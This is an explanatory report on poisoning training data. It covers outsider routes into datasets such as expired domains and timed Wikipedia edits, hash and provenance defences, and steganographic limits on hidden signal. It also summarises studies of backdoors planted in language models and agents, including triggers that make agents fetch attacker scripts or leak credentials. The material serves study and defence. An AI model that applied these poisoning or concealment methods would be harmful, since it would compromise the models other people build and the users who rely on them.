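# How much hidden signal images, audio, text, code and tables can carry, and what that means for the security of training data

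## How training data is poisoned and who could notice

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier or web pages and books for a language model. Data poisoning means adding or altering some of those examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, language models and models that work on medical and financial tables.

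A poisoned item has no effect if someone removes it before training, so the attacker also has to keep it from being noticed. How hard that is depends on the kind of data. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, and most of them can change slightly without any visible effect. A row of a customer table may hold a dozen values, all of which a person can read. The more the data can change without anyone noticing, the less people can rely on inspection to decide whether to trust a training set.

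### What attackers want

Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, aims to degrade a whole model until nobody can use it. In an early example that NIST describes, researchers showed that a spam filter that keeps learning from new mail can be poisoned with spam containing words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages. Label flipping, in which the attacker attaches wrong labels to training items, can have the same effect but may require mislabeling a large share of the training set.

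Other attackers want a model to fail on one chosen input and work normally on everything else. In 2021 Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, demonstrated this on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They chose a photograph and a wrong category for it, then added copies of the photograph to the training set with captions from that category. With three such pairs among 3 million, the trained model put the photograph in the chosen category, one of a thousand possible categories, in 40% of trials.

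A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a visual pattern, a sound, a word or a value in a table. Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch in the corner of 300 different training images, 0.01% of the set, and gave all of them captions from one category. Half of their attempts succeeded in making the model assign new images with the patch to that category. On images without the patch, the models were about as accurate as unpoisoned models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists specific tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), whole sentences and writing styles as triggers for text.

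Attackers of language models can also have an aim that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who want a model to pass particular claims or recommendations on to its users. They trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models came to favour the same company. This bias needs no trigger and affects a whole topic.

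Anyone who looked at the miscaptioned photographs in the CLIP attacks would see that something was wrong. With a clean-label poison, the label or accompanying answer still looks correct to a person. For example, an attacker might slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", so that the model learns something false from it. NIST defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the items but not their labels. It gives malware detection as a realistic case, where attackers can submit program files to a threat-intelligence service and anti-virus tools assign the labels.

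### Few items or small changes

People often confuse the two quantities that describe the size of a poisoning attack. The poison rate is the share of training items that the attacker controls. The other quantity is how far the attacker changes each of those items.

Carlini and Terzis needed to poison only 0.0001% of the data for their single photograph, but each of the three pairs was plainly wrong. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, used a high poison rate but changed each published image as little as possible. They wanted companies to be able to publish images that competitors could not use for training. *Trainwreck* (2023), an attack that degrades image classifiers, also relies on changes that are hard to see in a single image, so a team with a disappointing model may blame the architecture or training procedure and never suspect the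 data.

Checking samples is unlikely to find poisoned items when they are rare. A reviewer who draws 10,000 random items from a set of 3 million has about a 1% chance of drawing any of three poisoned ones, however crude they are. With 300 poisoned items the chance rises to about 63%, but the reviewer would still have to recognise one. If every item carries a small change, the reviewer will certainly see altered items but may not notice the changes.

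An attacker may control only a few lines of a long web page, so the same attack can poison very different percentages of documents and tokens. Graf and colleagues therefore use a token poison rate, the fraction of all training tokens that come from poison. They tested rates between 0.001% and 0.1%.

### How outsiders get data into a training set

For years, researchers studying poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, first released in February 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could do so.

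Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and republishing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and legally awkward. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and whoever buys one decides what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such public datasets, which is roughly 40,000 pictures in the first or 75,000 in the second.

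This attack can also work on a new list. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, but its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that day. Anyone could have bought those domains for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

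They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Swapping 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the set, changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of trials. The attacker cannot change the captions, so this fits NIST's definition of a clean-label attack. However, a person who saw a swapped picture beside its caption would notice the mismatch.

Wikipedia is open to a different method, which the same paper calls frontrunning. Many training sets take their Wikipedia text from snapshots that the encyclopedia publishes twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism, but a bad edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. An outsider can predict when a page will be copied to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have placed malicious text in 6.5% of English articles. They consider this estimate conservative,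 although they expect editing limits and bans to keep any real attempt below it. They made no edits themselves. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Attackers can also write on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open text datasets. They estimate from simulations that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an attacker's comment into a training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open text dataset. Advertisements did not offer another route, because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

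Carlini and colleagues searched for real split-view attacks and found none. The one domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. But deliberately bad data has reached training sets in other ways. Some opponents of AI training run crawler tarpits, which serve an endless maze of generated pages, or data-poisoning services, which supply text and code that reads well but is wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. Their operators want to obstruct training in general, so they belong with the attackers who degrade a model.

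### Hashes and provenance records

Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different number. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each picture beside its address. The download tool recomputes the hash and discards any picture whose hash does not match.

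Hash checks discard a lot of good data. Conceptual Captions 3M, a caption dataset from 2018, began with 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites re-encode, resize and crop pictures for ordinary reasons, and each of these edits changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same under small visual changes, would keep more of these pictures. But an attacker can exploit that tolerance by crafting a poisoned picture that still matches.

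Only some datasets have adopted hashes since 2023. Six, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) did the same for CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images, and said they were following the poisoning work. The hashes matter for CommonPool because every user has to crawl the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Three datasets released after the warning, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, did not include hashes.

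Download scripts don't always check a dataset's published hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each of two older face datasets that had hashes, and only one script per dataset verified them. They then added SHA-256 verification to *img2dataset*, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The tool's documentation lists the check as off by default, and the example command uses MD5, an older hash function that *Trainwreck* advises against.

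Some maintainers avoid the problem by keeping the files. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images because other people can change what a link leads to. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset of photographs of dog droppings, uses storage in which a file's hash is its address, so an altered file gets a different address.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashing all raw data, checking the hashes at download and having maintainers re-crawl the data regularly. It also recommends a signed log of where each item came from and who changed it, which allows additions but not deletions. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, proposes a similar scheme. It includes a Merkle tree, which condenses the hashes of all items into one short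 value that changes if any item does.

Wikipedia's snapshots need a different remedy because the attacker acts before the snapshot is taken. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as happening at known times.

A matching hash proves only that an item has not changed since the maintainer recorded its hash, so a malicious comment posted before the crawl will pass. The NSA guidance acknowledges this limit for crawled web data, which has no trusted original to hash, and suggests accepting content only if it appears on many different sites. Otherwise, someone has to examine the content itself.

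### Who could notice

Human annotators check one item at a time and catch what looks or sounds wrong, such as a false caption or a visible patch. They review very little of a web-scale dataset.

An automated filter checks data only against fixed rules about language, length, repetition, blocked sites or duplicates. Carlini and Terzis stress that the usual cleaning tools were designed to remove obvious noise, not to defend against an attacker.

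A statistical test compares measurements of an item, or of the whole set, with those of clean data, and can detect differences that no person would perceive. The test relies on the assumption, stated by NIST, that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones. An attacker can undermine this assumption by imitating the clean data closely enough.

Another model can score items for quality or compare their meaning, based on patterns it learned in its own training. Carlini and colleagues used CLIP this way to look for tampering in LAION-400M. The comparison flagged about 175 million images as changed within months of the dataset's release. That was too many to inspect by hand, so they checked a few thousand of the dataset's web domains and found nothing malicious.

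Testing a finished model shows only how it behaves on the inputs the tester tries. NIST notes that ordinary accuracy scores usually expose an attack that degrades the whole model. It also describes an older method that applies this check earlier, by leaving out any training item whose addition lowers accuracy. Accuracy scores do not reveal an attack that targets a single photograph or uses a trigger the tester does not know. Li and colleagues describe more thorough tests that look for signs of a backdoor in a trained model, but these require access to the model's internals and a small set of data known to be clean.

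## What a hidden-perturbation budget is and how to measure it

Annotators, filters and statistical tests miss different things, so how much an attacker can hide depends on who is checking. The hidden-perturbation budget puts a number on this. Take an item x, such as a photograph, and an inspector who accepts or rejects each item. The budget is the set of altered versions of x that this inspector accepts, and its size is the base-2 logarithm of their number:

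budget in bits = log₂ (number of versions that pass)

The count includes x itself, so an inspector who accepts only the original leaves a budget of zero bits. Every doubling of the count adds one bit to the budget. If each of ten pixels can go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and an inspector who accepts them all leaves a budget of just under 16 bits.

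The definition also has to fix the inspector's false-alarm rate, the share of clean items that it rejects. Otherwise an inspector could bring every budget to zero by rejecting everything. Real filters need a low rate, because even at 1% a filter would throw away 4 million clean pictures from a set the size of LAION-400M.

This way of counting comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking item. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) describes a detector by its "permissible set", the set of signals it lets through. In one example, a detector rejects any string of bits with more 1s than 0s. Of the 16 possible four-bit strings, 11 pass, so a string can carry about 3.5 hidden bits (log₂ 11). A stricter detector that allowed at most one 1 would pass only five of the same 16 strings, lowering the capacity to about 2.3 bits.

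In the same example, the detector rejects exactly half of all 101-bit strings, but this lowers the budget only from 101 bits to 100. A detector has to reject nearly every possible alteration to make a large budget small.

Adding a second detector can't enlarge the budget, because an item must then pass both, but changing the data between the two checks can enlarge it. Harmsen and Pearlman imagine one detector that rejects signals with a positive average and another that rejects signals with a negative average. Together they reject almost everything. But if a process between them flips the sign of every signal, any signal that starts with a negative average passes both. Real pipelines resize, compress and clean data between checks, so the order of the steps also affects the budget.

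The definition also applies to a whole dataset. If an inspector judges each item separately, the numbers of passing versions multiply, so the budgets in bits add. A thousand images with 100 bits each then have a joint budget of 100,000 bits. An inspector who looks at the whole dataset may reject combinations of items that would each pass alone, which makes the joint budget smaller.

### People, tests and meaning

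The perceptual budget applies when the inspector is a person looking, listening or reading. The statistical budget applies when the inspector is a test that compares items with clean data. The semantic budget covers the changes that preserve an item's meaning or function, even if they are plainly visible.

A change can fit one of these budgets and exceed another. Replacing "large" with "big" in a sentence exceeds the perceptual budget of a reader who has both versions, because that reader sees the difference at once. The same change fits the semantic budget, because the sentence still means the same thing.

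Suppose an attacker overwrites the last binary digit of every pixel value with a random digit. No value moves by more than one brightness level, and nobody can see the difference. But the overwriting evens out the counts within each pair of values that differ only in that digit. If the clean picture had 900 pixels at level 100 and 700 at level 101, the altered one has about 800 of each. A test that looks for evened-out pairs will flag the picture, so the change fits the perceptual budget but exceeds the statistical one. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, make the same distinction between watermarking, where the marked item only has to look like the original, and steganography, where it also has to withstand statistical analysis.

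A changed table entry can get past both people and tests. Suppose someone changes a customer's age from 41 to 47. Reviewers can see the new value but don't notice the change because they don't know the original, and the value passes tests because many customers are 47. The change is still outside the semantic budget because it makes the row false.

Any statement of a budget therefore has to specify whether the inspector has the original. A reviewer with a trusted copy of the table would catch the new age immediately. At the extreme, a cryptographic hash check passes only an exact copy, so the budget is practically zero. An inspector without the original may accept a completely different item that looks ordinary, so the budget covers replacements as well as small edits.

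### Capacity and epsilon

Embedding capacity is how much data a method can store in an item, whether or not anyone can detect it. Researchers usually quote it in bits per pixel. *Shackled Dancing* (2025), a method that hides data in images while a diffusion model generates them, stores between 1 and 4 bits per pixel and recovers the message without errors. The pictures look natural, but a statistical test might still detect the hidden data.

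Steganographic capacity is how much data a sender can hide in an item without detection while a receiver can still read it. Harmsen and Pearlman require the chances of detection and of misreading to both shrink towards zero as the item grows. If nothing alters the item in transit, the capacity per element is the budget divided by the number of elements, in the limit of very long items. Compression can reduce the capacity below the budget because it makes some altered versions identical, so the receiver can't tell which one was sent.

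Epsilon (ε) is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, usually written as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. With ε = 1/255, each value has three options, or about 1.6 bits. Multiplying this by the number of values in the picture gives a budget only if the inspector accepts every combination. Researchers use ε as a stand-in for what people can't see, but it allows the same change in a clear sky as in a gravel path. Vlasov (2019) explains in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* that changes in smooth areas are much easier to detect.

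### Relative entropy

Counting the versions that pass works for one particular inspector. To cover every possible test at once, theorists compare probabilities. Let P give the probability of each possible clean item, and Q the probability of each possible item after the attacker's changes. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difference by relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

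D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible items x. In Cachin's definition, as Wang and Moulin present it, a hiding method is perfectly secure if D is zero, which requires P and Q to be identical. A weaker version only requires D to stay below a small limit. (Cachin writes that limit as ε, but it has nothing to do with the limit on pixels.)

Relative entropy, D, limits how well any test can detect altered items. An inspector can reject clean items or pass altered ones, and the rates of these two errors add up to 1 if the inspector guesses without looking. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) applies a standard inequality by which no test can bring the sum below 1 − √(D/2). If D is 0.02, the sum is at least 0.9, so even an ideal inspector does little better than guessing.

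When elements are independent, the relative entropy of the whole item is the sum over its elements, so a change that is negligible in each pixel can become obvious across a million pixels. Wang and Moulin criticise another of Cachin's definitions for this reason, because it requires only that D divided by the number of elements tends to zero. D itself can still grow without limit, in which case detection eventually becomes certain.

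### The square root law

How many elements can an attacker change if D must stay fixed? *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) starts with the simplest case, an item of n independent bits. Suppose each clean bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the attacker changes a fraction β of all n bits from 0 to 1.

The inspector counts the ones. A clean item has n/2 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The changes add βn ones, which shifts the count by 2β√n standard deviations. The square of this shift, 4nβ², determines how easily a test can detect the changes. Relative entropy grows in the same way and is approximately 2nβ² when β is small.

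The square arises because D is at its minimum, zero, when the attacker changes nothing. A smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum, so the first few changes raise D very little, and doubling β makes D four times as large. To keep nβ² constant as the item grows, β has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of changes, βn, grows in proportion to √n.

| | 10,000 elements | 1,000,000 elements |
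|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the number of ones | 50 | 500 |
| Changes that keep D at 0.02 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of elements changed | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| D if the attacker changes 0.1% of elements | 0.02 | 2 |
| Ways to place the permitted changes, in bits | 101 | 1,368 |

An item 100 times as large allows only 10 times as many changes. An attacker who still changed 0.1% of the elements in the larger item would shift the count by two standard deviations, and a simple threshold test would be right about 84% of the time. The number of bits grows somewhat faster than the number of changes, because a larger item has more places to put each change. This is why some versions of the law give the capacity as √n log n.

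Ker's theorem shows that if the number of changes grows faster than √n, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. The law also holds when a sender spreads a message over many items and the inspector combines the evidence from all of them. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, and *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for a model in which each element depends on the one before it.

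The constant in front of √n depends on the kind of data and the kind of change. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) relates this constant to Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changing a small fraction of the data. Changes that resemble the data's natural variation have low Fisher information, so an attacker can make more of them.

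The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2008 Ker and three colleagues tested real hiding methods on images and found the expected pattern. Vlasov repeated the work with newer tools on two sets of roughly 10,000 photographs each, cropped to different sizes. The hiding method concentrated its changes in textured areas, and the detector used more than 22,000 measurements of each photograph. The law still appeared to hold, and √n log n seemed to describe the capacity more precisely.

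In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) found that the square root law did not fit their detectors. They hid 0.4 bits per pixel in 256 by 256 pixel images and used the √n log n version of the law to choose a payload of 0.225 bits per pixel for 512 by 512 images. If the law held, a neural network trained on each size would have been equally accurate on both, but it was right 69% of the time on the small images and 62% on the larger ones.

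They then searched for the payload at each image size that a second network would detect equally well. When the images grew from 256 by 256 to 1024 by 1024 pixels, which is 16 times as many pixels, this payload rose from about 26,000 bits to about 303,000, almost 12 times as much. The law would have allowed only a fivefold increase.

This is consistent with the law, which concerns the best possible detector. Real networks may fail to use all the evidence in a large image. El-Arsh and colleagues likewise calculated limits far below the payloads of practical hiding methods, and attributed the gap to the lack of an optimal detector. For a training set, the law therefore describes what the best possible test could catch, and today's filters may miss much more.

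### When the hidden amount grows in proportion to size

In the example with coin-like bits, an attacker can get around the law if they know that clean bits are independent and evenly split. They can replace any of the bits with fresh random bits without changing the probabilities, so D stays at zero and all n bits can carry a message.

Wang and Moulin prove that this is possible more generally for items made of independent elements with known probabilities. They start with a watermarking code that preserves how often each value occurs, then shuffle the positions in a secret order that the sender and receiver share. The result has exactly the same distribution as clean data, and the message can grow in proportion to n.

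The difference depends on who knows the distribution of clean data. Ker explains in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) that a sender who knows the exact distribution can hide data perfectly, with capacity proportional to n, while the square root law applies when the sender's knowledge is imperfect and the detector's is perfect. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, and according to the 2009 proof for Markov covers, this kind of uncertainty makes perfect hiding in digital media unlikely.

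A sender can gain that knowledge by writing an item from scratch. Wang and Moulin point out that a sender who can choose the item needs no original and only has to produce something that follows the right distribution. In an old method, the sender searches a collection of ordinary items for one whose hash equals the message. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 20-bit message takes about a million tries.

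Language models have removed this obstacle for text, because they calculate the probability of every possible next token. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a method that uses the hidden message to choose among those tokens. The number of hidden bits per token comes close to the entropy of the model's predictions, which is the average number of bits needed to specify each choice, so the total grows with the length of the text. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) likewise applies the square root law when the total divergence is fixed above zero, and gives generation entropy as the limit when the divergence is zero and the sender has a secret key.

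This guarantee is relative to the model's ordinary output. If the clean data is human writing, the model's output differs from it even without a hidden message, and a test may detect that difference. The exception therefore matters most for datasets that already contain a lot of machine-written text.

A sender can also hide more when the inspector doesn't know the exact noise level. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a sender who hides a transmission in noise. When everyone knows the noise level exactly, about √n bits can go undetected. When they know only that it lies within some range, the amount can grow in proportion to n.

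For example, suppose the inspector of the bits in the table knows only that the share of ones in clean data is between 49% and 51%, with every value equally likely. An attacker who changes 0.1% of the elements moves the share by a twentieth of that range, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty however large the item is. In an item with a million elements, that is 1,000 changes, ten times the number in the table.

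An inspector who doesn't know the noise level can sometimes measure it. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, describe earlier work in which the inspector does this during quiet periods, and the square root limit applies again. They restore the sender's advantage by adding a transmitter that keeps changing the noise at random, so earlier measurements no longer show the current level. For training data, a trusted clean sample could serve the same purpose as a quiet period, as long as new data resembles it. New web data may not, since topics and writing habits change.

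### Bits that fit and bits that a model learns

Steganography assumes a receiver who wants the message and knows how to extract it, usually with a secret key. A well-encrypted message looks like random noise without the key, so a model in training, which has no key, can't learn any general rule from it. An image may therefore hold hundreds of thousands of hidden bits without teaching the model anything the attacker wants.

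*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this difference using entropy, which measures the unpredictable content of data, and epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. A random message has as much entropy as its length allows but practically no epiplexity, while a pattern that always appears with the same label has very little entropy and is easy to learn.

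A poisoner therefore needs a pattern that recurs. Suppose 300 images each carry a faint pattern of brighter and darker pixels. If the pattern is the same in all of them, averaging the changes recovers it at full strength. If each image has its own random pattern, the patterns mostly cancel and the average has only about 6% of that strength. Training has a similar effect because each step adjusts the model to reduce its average error over a batch of examples, so influences in unrelated directions largely cancel.

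Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard patch worked this way, and specifying its category out of a thousand takes only about ten bits. Large models can also memorise an arbitrary string that appears often enough, but the repetition makes that string a recurring pattern too.

Requiring the same pattern to recur across many images leaves the attacker far fewer choices. If 300 images have a budget of 100 bits each and the attacker can alter each one independently, the total is 30,000 bits. If they must all carry the same pattern, the attacker makes only one choice, worth at most 100 bits. A recurring pattern is also easier to detect, because an inspector can average the images that carry it to make it stand out, much as training does. But the inspector must first find those images among millions, which is difficult without knowing what to look for.

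## How much hidden signal an attack needs

A backdoor needs only a small part of the signal that can be hidden in each item. The model only has to learn whether an input contains the trigger, which is one bit per input, and what to do when it does. The trigger should also be rare in clean data, because if clean items happen to contain it, the model learns to ignore it. If the bits in clean data behave like independent fair coin flips, a fixed 20-bit pattern appears by chance in about one clean item in a million, so 20 hidden bits per item are enough for a usable trigger.

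Some triggers need no added pattern. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input sets off the backdoor, so searching those inputs for a suspicious word or symbol would find nothing. With 90 poisoned training samples, the attack had an average success rate of 91%.

### Strength per item and number of items

A simple calculation shows how far repetition makes up for a weak signal. Suppose every image gets a score for how closely it matches the attacker's pattern. Clean images score zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the pattern adds s to the score of each poisoned image. If m poisoned images share an answer that no clean image has, their average score is s, while chance moves the average of m images by only about 1/√m. Dividing one by the other gives

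signal-to-noise ratio = s√m

The table shows how many poisoned images bring this ratio to 5, a value that chance alone almost never produces.

| Strength per image (s) | Poisoned images needed | Share of a million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.0025% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 25% |

An attacker who halves the strength of the hidden pattern must poison four times as many images. At a strength of 0.5, even a test based on the exact pattern would correctly classify a single image as poisoned or clean only about 60% of the time, but 100 poisoned images together carry a clear signal.

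The attacker needs more images in a clean-label attack, where clean images share the poisoned images' label. In a category of M images, m poisoned ones with signal strength s raise the average score by ms/M, while chance moves it by about 1/√M. The ratio of the signal to chance therefore drops to ms/√M. At a strength of 0.5 in a category of 10,000 images, the attacker needs 1,000 poisoned images instead of 100.

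Neural networks do not compute this average, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but do not predict how well real attacks will work. Experiments are consistent with the trade-off. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-tested published attacks on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, including some attacks that had visibly distorted the pictures. When they capped the change to any pixel at 8/255, every attack became less effective. The attacks in *RPP* (2026) also performed poorly when both the poison rate and the trigger were small.

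An attack's success rate can rise much more steeply than the formula suggests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors in a small add-on that adapts a language model to a task. With 15 poisoned examples the backdoor was barely measurable, with 19 it worked about half the time, and with 23 it worked more than 90% of the time. From 15 to 23 examples, s√m grows by only 24%.

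### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

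The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began like ordinary text, then contained the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as working if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

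Anyone who opened one of these documents would see the gibberish, so the attack uses no perceptual budget and depends on nobody opening them.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each of them less effective. They suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

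Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, weakened the backdoors. When the researchers fine-tuned the German-switching model on clean examples that taught it to answer in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Commercial models are fine-tuned extensively before release, so the experiment left open whether an attacker who can tamper only with the pretraining text, the web pages a model learns from first, could affect the finished product.

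### A backdoor that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The models used the design of the open Qwen3 models and trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: example conversations, training on which of two answers people prefer, and automatically graded practice on command-line tasks. This turned the models into agents, which act on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made them issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

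One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one response contained the command, since a real attacker would get many chances.

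| Model size | File path: at least 1 of 32 | File path: single response | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 | Rare string: single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure that drew the most attention therefore corresponds to about half of responses. For the rare string, if the 32 tries per prompt were independent, a 1.8% success rate per try would give at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a few prompts, and the trigger almost never worked on the rest.

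After post-training, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses to similar tasks that lacked the trigger, and their scores on general benchmarks matched those of unpoisoned models. The three clean stages hardly weakened the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

The poisoned documents behind these figures read like changelogs, forum answers and other technical writing, and they stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that showed the attack in sample conversations. Their format makes these easier to filter, and they worked far worse, reaching only 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. Making the poison look ordinary therefore didn't weaken the attack in these tests.

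This behaviour needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested lower doses for the rare string in single runs of the largest model. Success over 32 responses fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 longer documents that had reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. With 250 of the short documents, success after post-training was zero in every run.

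### Count or share

An attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned items or on their share of the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues argued in 2021 that percentages are a poor basis for comparing attacks, because attacks that poison the same percentage can succeed at very different rates in datasets of different sizes.

For backdoors, most of the evidence favours the count. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the number of poisoned ones required. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples:

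success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that the number needed grows little with dataset size.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent leak the user's credentials once the date reaches a certain year. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in the Llama experiment.

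The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies between experiments and with training settings. It was a few dozen in some fine-tuning experiments and about a thousand in this one. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each update, cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The agent study is inconclusive. Hu and colleagues placed 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger in training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, one for each model size. Success rates over 32 responses were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively, and didn't consistently rise or fall with either the share of poison or the size of the model. Each rate comes from a single run, and results at the full dose varied widely between repeated runs.

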